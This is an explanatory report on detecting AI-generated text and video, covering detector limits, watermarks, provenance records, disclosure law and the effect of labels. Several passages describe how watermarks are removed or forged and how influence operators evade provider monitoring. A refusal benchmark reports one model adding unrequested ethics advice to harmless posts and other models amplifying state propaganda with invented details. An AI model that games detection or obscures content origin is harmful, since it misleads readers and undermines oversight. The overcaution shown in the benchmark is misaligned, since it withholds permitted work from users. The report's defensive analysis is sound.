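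If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Given pairs of one human text and one AI text, it would rank at least 32% of them wrongly. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models would imitate people more closely, lowering TV and making detection steadily less reliable.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single sample, while a social media account usually offers many. Suppose that 60% of a model's posts and 40% of a person's contain a certain phrase, and that the posts are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.2, and one post is weak evidence of which wrote it. Over 100 posts, the model will use the phrase about 60 times and the person about 40, a gap that rarely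 disappears by chance. In general, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the TV means collecting about four times as much text. The simplest version of the proof assumes independent samples from one source, and an operator can break this assumption by mixing human and generated posts or by replacing accounts often.

### Recent tests on text

On long texts, the 2021 prediction that good generators would make good detectors has come true, but only recently. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 models the same plain instructions and asked whether a person or an AI had written a document. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 55% right, little better than guessing, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 94%. In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as the detector Pangram. It wrongly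 flagged one of 9,687 human texts, and Pangram flagged none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did similar work for $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. One of the researchers works at Pangram, which has little to gain from that price comparison.

Chakraborty and colleagues show that the share of AI texts a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text. Catching 97% with almost no false positives, as in these results, therefore requires a TV of at least about 0.97. So models still write very differently from people in documents of this kind, which averaged 751 words. Social media posts are much shorter. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) tested detectors on single posts, and some that were almost perfect on their own training data did substantially worse on posts from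 real bots.

Detectors can also fail to catch text from new models when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by a company's older models, allowed them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts, and tested them on rewrites by the company's next model. The detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites from each of 18 new versions out of 20, but only 26.6% of those from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Both models used a noticeably different vocabulary from their predecessors. An older version of Pangram than the one Desai and colleagues tested also missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, while wrongly flagging just one of 5,000 human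 abstracts.

Training a detector on the new model's output brought the typical catch rate back above 99%, so the defender can recover, but only after collecting that output. To cover all 23 versions, Nakajima and Mizuno ran a separate detector for each and flagged an abstract if any one of them flagged it. This wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

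### Recent tests on video

Video detectors perform much worse. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found that no commercial product reached 90% accuracy on deepfakes that had circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUROC compared with earlier tests, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which leaves them close to guessing. Open-source detectors for still images soon improved. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reported one with 81% accuracy, against 82% for the best commercial detector.

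The same thing then happened with newer video generators. In DF26, nine published detectors with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 on an older collection fell to between 0.44 and 0.70. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, whereas the new generators synthesize the entire scene. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one recent generator, its AUROC rose to at least 0.93 on three of four commercial generators but stayed at 0.70 on the fourth. Training on a different generator barely helped. Outdated training data therefore explains much of the failure, but adding recent clips does not reliably fix it.

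In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a test closer to the fake war footage of 2025 and 2026. They took 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events and used nine generators to continue each clip from its first frame. Seven detectors that had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public tests averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 on this one, depending on the generator. A score below 0.5 means a detector tends to rate real clips as more likely to be fake than the generated ones.

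Two language models fine-tuned to detect AI video caught 46.0% of the fakes on average across five configurations, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated what happens to a clip when it is shared on social media. General-purpose models did a little better than the older detectors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 63% accuracy. Models released later in 2026 improved so much on text that they may do better on video too, but neither study tested them.

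### From a test to a platform

A detector that does well in a test can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a platform where its targets are rare. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 posts come from influence operations, and a detector catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 targets and 9,900 of the 990,000 other posts. Only 48% of the 18,900 flagged posts are targets, so a platform that deleted them all would remove more legitimate posts than posts from influence operations.

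The false positive rate matters most here. At 0.01%, the rate Gemini 4 Carbon achieved on human documents, the detector would wrongly flag 99 of 990,000 human posts, and 99% of its flags would be correct. But Carbon flagged 0.5% of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. Some of those articles may have been AI-written, but if none were, the share of correct flags would drop to about 65%. Video detection is far less reliable. When the seven detectors in the crisis test were allowed to flag 5% of real clips, they caught about 6% of the fakes. Among a million clips with 10,000 fakes, that would mean 600 correct flags and 49,500 wrong ones.

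Checking whole accounts can make detection better or worse. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that combining weak evidence from many posts helps. But if a platform suspends an account whenever it flags a single post, errors accumulate. With a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, 63% of innocent people with 100 posts would lose their accounts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found a milder version of this effect among university applicants, who submit several essays each. False positives also rose sharply when the researchers counted a "mixed" verdict as AI use.

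Even a perfect AI detector could not reliably identify disinformation. It would flag an honest immigrant who uses ChatGPT to correct a post, and it would miss articles that Dark Clark's unwitting researchers wrote themselves. As more people write with AI, detecting its use will be less helpful for inferring intent.

The 2021 idea of examining how content spreads comes closer to detecting the actual offence, which is hidden coordination. But this method can also be manipulated. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which fake comments and bot-generated shares made false stories look as if real users had spread them.

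### What an AI company can see

Platforms see the finished post, while a company that runs a chatbot can see how it was made, including which accounts belong together, what their users ask for and when, and often why. For instance, no analysis of a published article could have uncovered Dark Clark's internal reports. A provider can therefore judge intent from a pattern of requests, even when each request looks innocent. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman correctly predicted that most operators would use models run by larger companies, which would need to look for misuse internally.

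But operators often split their work across several services, so each provider may see only a translation job or a harmless-looking picture. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that they combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and that some use different companies' models at different stages, as Stop News did.

When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see how it is used, and the operator can also remove its safety training. *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026), from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, tested eight models and gave them vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. The centre considered open models without their safety controls an acute risk. Nobody knows what share of operations model providers catch, because their reports can list only the ones they found.

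### Refusals

A model can also prevent misuse by refusing to help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers for this in July 2026. Each week, its system collects about a million items from media and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and picks 50 claims that would do harm if people believed them. The researchers ask each model to write a post promoting each claim, using four framings that range from a bare request to a role as an influencer or campaigner. A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse.

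Scores ranged from 9.3% for Mistral's Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and model size did not explain the difference. The three Ministral models added invented details in more than 60% of their responses. GPT-5.6 Sol always wrote a post but toned down the claim about a third of the time.

Quelle and colleagues tested whether the high scorers were recognizing propaganda or just avoiding politics. They also requested posts about 50 harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, and 50 well-supported criticisms of China. The table shows the percentage of requests that some of the models complied with.

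| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 70 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 72 | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 25 | 88 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 95 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67 | 96 | 18 |
| Ministral 14B | 91 | 96 | 98 |

Haiku's score comes partly from general caution. It often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics to harmless posts, which counted against it as watering down the claim. It still treated propaganda very differently from harmless facts, while Ministral treated the two almost the same. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash resisted writing criticism of China far more than other political content, so censorship probably inflates their scores.

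The test has limits. All the requests were in English, the models could not search the web to check claims, and some of the claims may be true, since the researchers excluded only those that a fact-check had confirmed. The test also measures only whether a model complies, and the provider may still notice the requests and close the account. However, a propagandist can try several models and needs only one that complies.

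## Can content be marked so that its origin can be checked?

A company can mark the content its models generate, so that checking its origin doesn't depend on a detector's estimate. The mark can be a watermark hidden in the content itself or an attached provenance record, which is signed data stating how the file was made and edited. Bosselut, Grossman and Newman proposed neither method in 2021, when they expected models to recognize generated content without such marks.

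Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued in *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* that no company should release a leading model without a free public tool that reliably recognizes the model's output. The company could watermark the model's text, or log everything the model writes and search the log on request. Pedreschi later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code on marking, which requires signatories to use watermarks but leaves logs optional, partly because logs pose a privacy risk.

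### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, add a step before each draw:

1. The previous token, combined with a secret key if the developer wants to keep the detector private, sets the starting point of a random number generator.
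2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model draws as usual.
4. To test a text later, a detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If two tokens would otherwise be equally likely and only one is green, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. But if "Obama" would normally follow "Barack" with 99.9% probability and is red, it still appears more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore mostly affects text where several tokens are plausible.

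In a text of *T* tokens written without the watermark, about γ*T* should be green by luck. If *G* are green, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Take γ = 0.25. A 200-token article should have 50 green tokens, so 100 give a z of about 8.2, which luck practically never produces. A 20-token post with 10 green tokens has the same proportion but a z of only 2.6, and about 1.4% of unmarked posts that short would have at least as many. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about 3 texts in 100,000. With half its tokens green, a text needs 48 tokens to reach that threshold.

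Pooling an account's posts makes a watermark easier to detect, as it helps other detectors. Ten such posts together provide as much evidence as the article if the same watermarked model wrote them all.

In a test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small open model at the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorized text.

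### SynthID-Text

The green list slightly distorts the model's word choices. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, avoids this by changing only the source of the randomness. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidates for the next word from its ordinary probabilities. The key and the preceding words determine whether each candidate scores 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score is chosen, and ties are broken at random. The full version uses more candidates in a knockout tournament, with new scores in each round.

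Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. Half the time the two draws differ, and the chosen word scores 1 three times in four. The other half, both draws are the same word, which scores 1 half the time. So 62.5% of the chosen words score 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. Across many contexts, each word is still chosen as often as it would be without the watermark. If only one word is suitable, both draws are the same and the choice adds no signal. This happens more often in factual passages and computer code, so they carry a weaker watermark.

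Google DeepMind tested the method on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference between marked and unmarked answers, nor did a controlled study in which people compared answers side by side. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably hurt quality, but they don't show how well it survives editing.

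Anthropic now uses a version of SynthID-Text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI's system, textGrain, marks text for eligible users in the EU, while business customers who build on its models can opt in anywhere (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). An operator using ChatGPT outside the EU, for example to write Spanish articles for Latin America, would therefore produce text without this mark.

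### Editing and forgery

The amount of editing a mark can survive depends on the text's length and on who is editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a 1,000-token text written by a model that never uses a red token, with half the vocabulary on the green list (γ = 0.5). An attacker who knows the lists and replaces 200 tokens in the most damaging places still leaves 600 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 6.3. To remove the mark, the attacker has to change roughly a quarter of the text.

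Deployed marks are more fragile. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's system catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives, but only 17% after a quarter of the words have changed. The theoretical case was much easier because it assumed a model that never used a red token, and such a model would write badly. OpenAI's false positive target is also more than 300 times the rate in that calculation. At a 1% rate, a school that checked 1,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about ten. These figures support the description of text watermarks in OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* as "early technologies with significant limitations".

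A theoretical result suggests that better engineering can't fully solve the problem. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no watermark can withstand every attacker, even if attackers don't know the key. They assume that an attacker can judge whether an answer is still good and can make random changes that often keep it good. They also assume that a manageable number of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other. Only a small share of good answers can carry the mark, since otherwise the detector would often flag unmarked text. An attacker who makes enough changes will therefore almost certainly end up with an unmarked answer of similar quality.

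The usual reply is that a mark can be useful even if it can be removed. Follow-up experiments on the green-list method found that the signal often survives paraphrasing by people or models, though the detector then needs more text. Many operators are also careless. DC Weekly published its model's notes along with its articles, and such a site probably won't bother to remove a watermark. Still, The Next Web (2026) reasonably objects that the mark catches honest users and misses deliberate evaders. Anthropic itself says that a light edit probably won't remove its watermark and a complete rewrite will.

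Forgery creates the opposite problem, because someone who can imitate a company's mark can make an authentic document look machine-written. This would help a politician dismiss a real leak. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev reported in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that they could imitate or remove several leading marks more than 80% of the time, for under $50. They mainly attacked green-list methods, so the figure may not apply to SynthID-Text.

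Human work can also end up with a genuine watermark without forgery. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries its watermark even if a person wrote the original. Detecting the watermark is evidence that Claude processed the text, but much weaker evidence about who had the ideas or whether they are true.

### Who can run the test

Most people can't check a text for Claude's watermark, though anyone can try Pangram, as Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic restricts the detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output. The restriction helps security because unlimited access would let an attacker test edits until the watermark disappeared, but it also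 makes readers rely on intermediaries. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had published no false positive or false negative rates.

Outsiders struggle even to confirm that a model's output is marked. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. The test has a model copy a string of digits and then choose one of four fruits, many times. If the output is watermarked, the preferred fruit should depend on the digits. The test had worked on models that researchers had watermarked themselves, but it found no sign of a watermark on Claude in ten configurations. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked when the words before it have already occurred. If Claude's version also counts words in the user's request, copying the digits leaves the choice of fruit unmarked.

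A redesigned test did find that Fable's choices depended on the digits, while those of two unmarked Claude models did not. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits much more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. After Anthropic added watermarks to the other two models, one of them showed an effect of the same size, with no refusals. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, although an open model without one had produced an equally large effect.

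### Images, audio and video

Images, audio and video have more room for a hidden signal than a short text does. For example, small changes to millions of pixels are invisible. Google's SynthID for these media is more widely used than any text mark. Google says it has marked 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Geryani, 2026, *AI Content Got Too Real*). In May 2026 OpenAI, Nvidia, the Korean company Kakao and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs announced that they would use it too. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, notes that people can now check for the mark in Gemini, Chrome and Google Search.

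A few hobbyists say they can remove SynthID from images. *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) reports that Google denies any of their methods work, but Google has an interest in saying so. The article's more important point is that many public models add no watermark, and anyone can train an open model to make images without one. So a SynthID mark is useful evidence that an image is synthetic, but its absence is very weak evidence that the image is real.

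### Provenance records

A provenance record can list the tool, the time and each edit, while a watermark usually conveys little more than which company's model was involved. The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Its records are known as Content Credentials.

When a program or camera saves a file, it records statements about the file, such as "this tool generated the image". It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. It signs both with a private key, and a certificate links that key to the signer, such as a company. An editing program can later add its own signed entry that refers to the first. The keys normally belong to the maker of the software or camera, so the photographer doesn't have to manage them.

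A valid signature on a content credential shows that someone with access to the key signed its statements and that the content hasn't changed since, but not that the statements are true. For example, a camera that signs its photographs would produce a valid signature for a photograph of a deepfake on a screen. Credentials also don't have to name a person. Claude's credentials state only that Claude made or processed the file.

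The system depends on signers behaving as expected. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that the Z6III camera would sign an image it hadn't captured. The camera itself produced the valid signature, so nobody had to steal a key. Revoking the certificates stopped people from trusting new fakes, but it also cast doubt on authentic photographs that the same cameras had signed.

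Provenance records are lost much more often than they are forged. A screenshot creates a new file without the old record, and OpenAI warns that uploading, converting or sharing a file can strip its metadata. Its image generators therefore add both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI says that Content Credentials carry more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

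Even an intact record helps only if the platform shows it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a fake video, made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying Content Credentials, to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it was synthetic, and only if they opened the description. In a larger audit that year by *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, platforms labelled only about 30% of more than 500 AI-generated posts. Platforms may have improved since, and new laws give them more reason to.

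### What the law requires

The EU has the broadest marking rules in the West. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the marking requirement in place. It took effect on August 2, 2026. According to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*, providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking.

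People and organizations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform the public on matters such as politics or health. The duty doesn't cover text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) spells out how providers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 companies and organizations have signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The main commitments for providers are:

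- Images, audio, video and document files must carry both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.
- Each provider must offer a free detector. It may restrict text detection to verified experts until the technology becomes more reliable.
- Providers must test their marks against ordinary processing, such as cropping and paraphrasing, and against deliberate removal and copying.
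- By February 2, 2027, providers must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that a journalist doesn't have to try each company's tool in turn.

The 200-token limit exempts most social media posts, and the code sets no minimum detection rate. A watermark that fails on 83% of lightly edited texts could therefore comply if regulators accept that nothing better is feasible.

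No US federal law requires watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer detection tools and embed disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Starting in January 2027, a 2025 amendment will also require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find. China's rules go further. Since September 2025, they have required AI services that generate content to add hidden labels, and in many cases visible ones. Chinese platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic.

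Open-weight models are the largest gap in content marking. The EU code encourages their developers to build watermarks into the models but doesn't require it. Other providers must ban the removal of metadata in their terms of use, but open-weight developers need only include a notice of the ban in their documentation. Stricter wording would probably achieve little, since people who run a model on their own computer can usually turn off the marking or use an older model that never had it. State propagandists also have no reason to obey European disclosure rules. The laws will mostly result in marks on content from people who don't intend to deceive anyone, but this will still make it easier to identify fakes made with popular apps.

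### Do labels change what people believe?

Even if a mark survives and the platform displays it, the label's effect depends on what the content is meant to do. An argument can apparently persuade people who know that a machine wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points on average, with no significant difference between the groups, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it.

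News depends more on trust in the source, and labels on news do have an effect, though not always a helpful one. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024) that labelling headlines as AI-generated made readers rate them as less accurate and made readers less willing to share them. The label lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. Its effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. A label about origin is thus a poor substitute for a fact-check, and it penalizes honest publishers who disclose their use of AI.

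Incomplete labelling could also make unlabelled fakes more credible. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings, readers judged the false headlines without one to be more accurate than they did when no headline carried a warning. AI labels convey something different, so the result may not fully apply to them. If it does, whatever escapes marking will seem more credible, including fakes from open-weight models. Labels also do little for the victims of fake sexual images, which can do harm without deceiving anyone.
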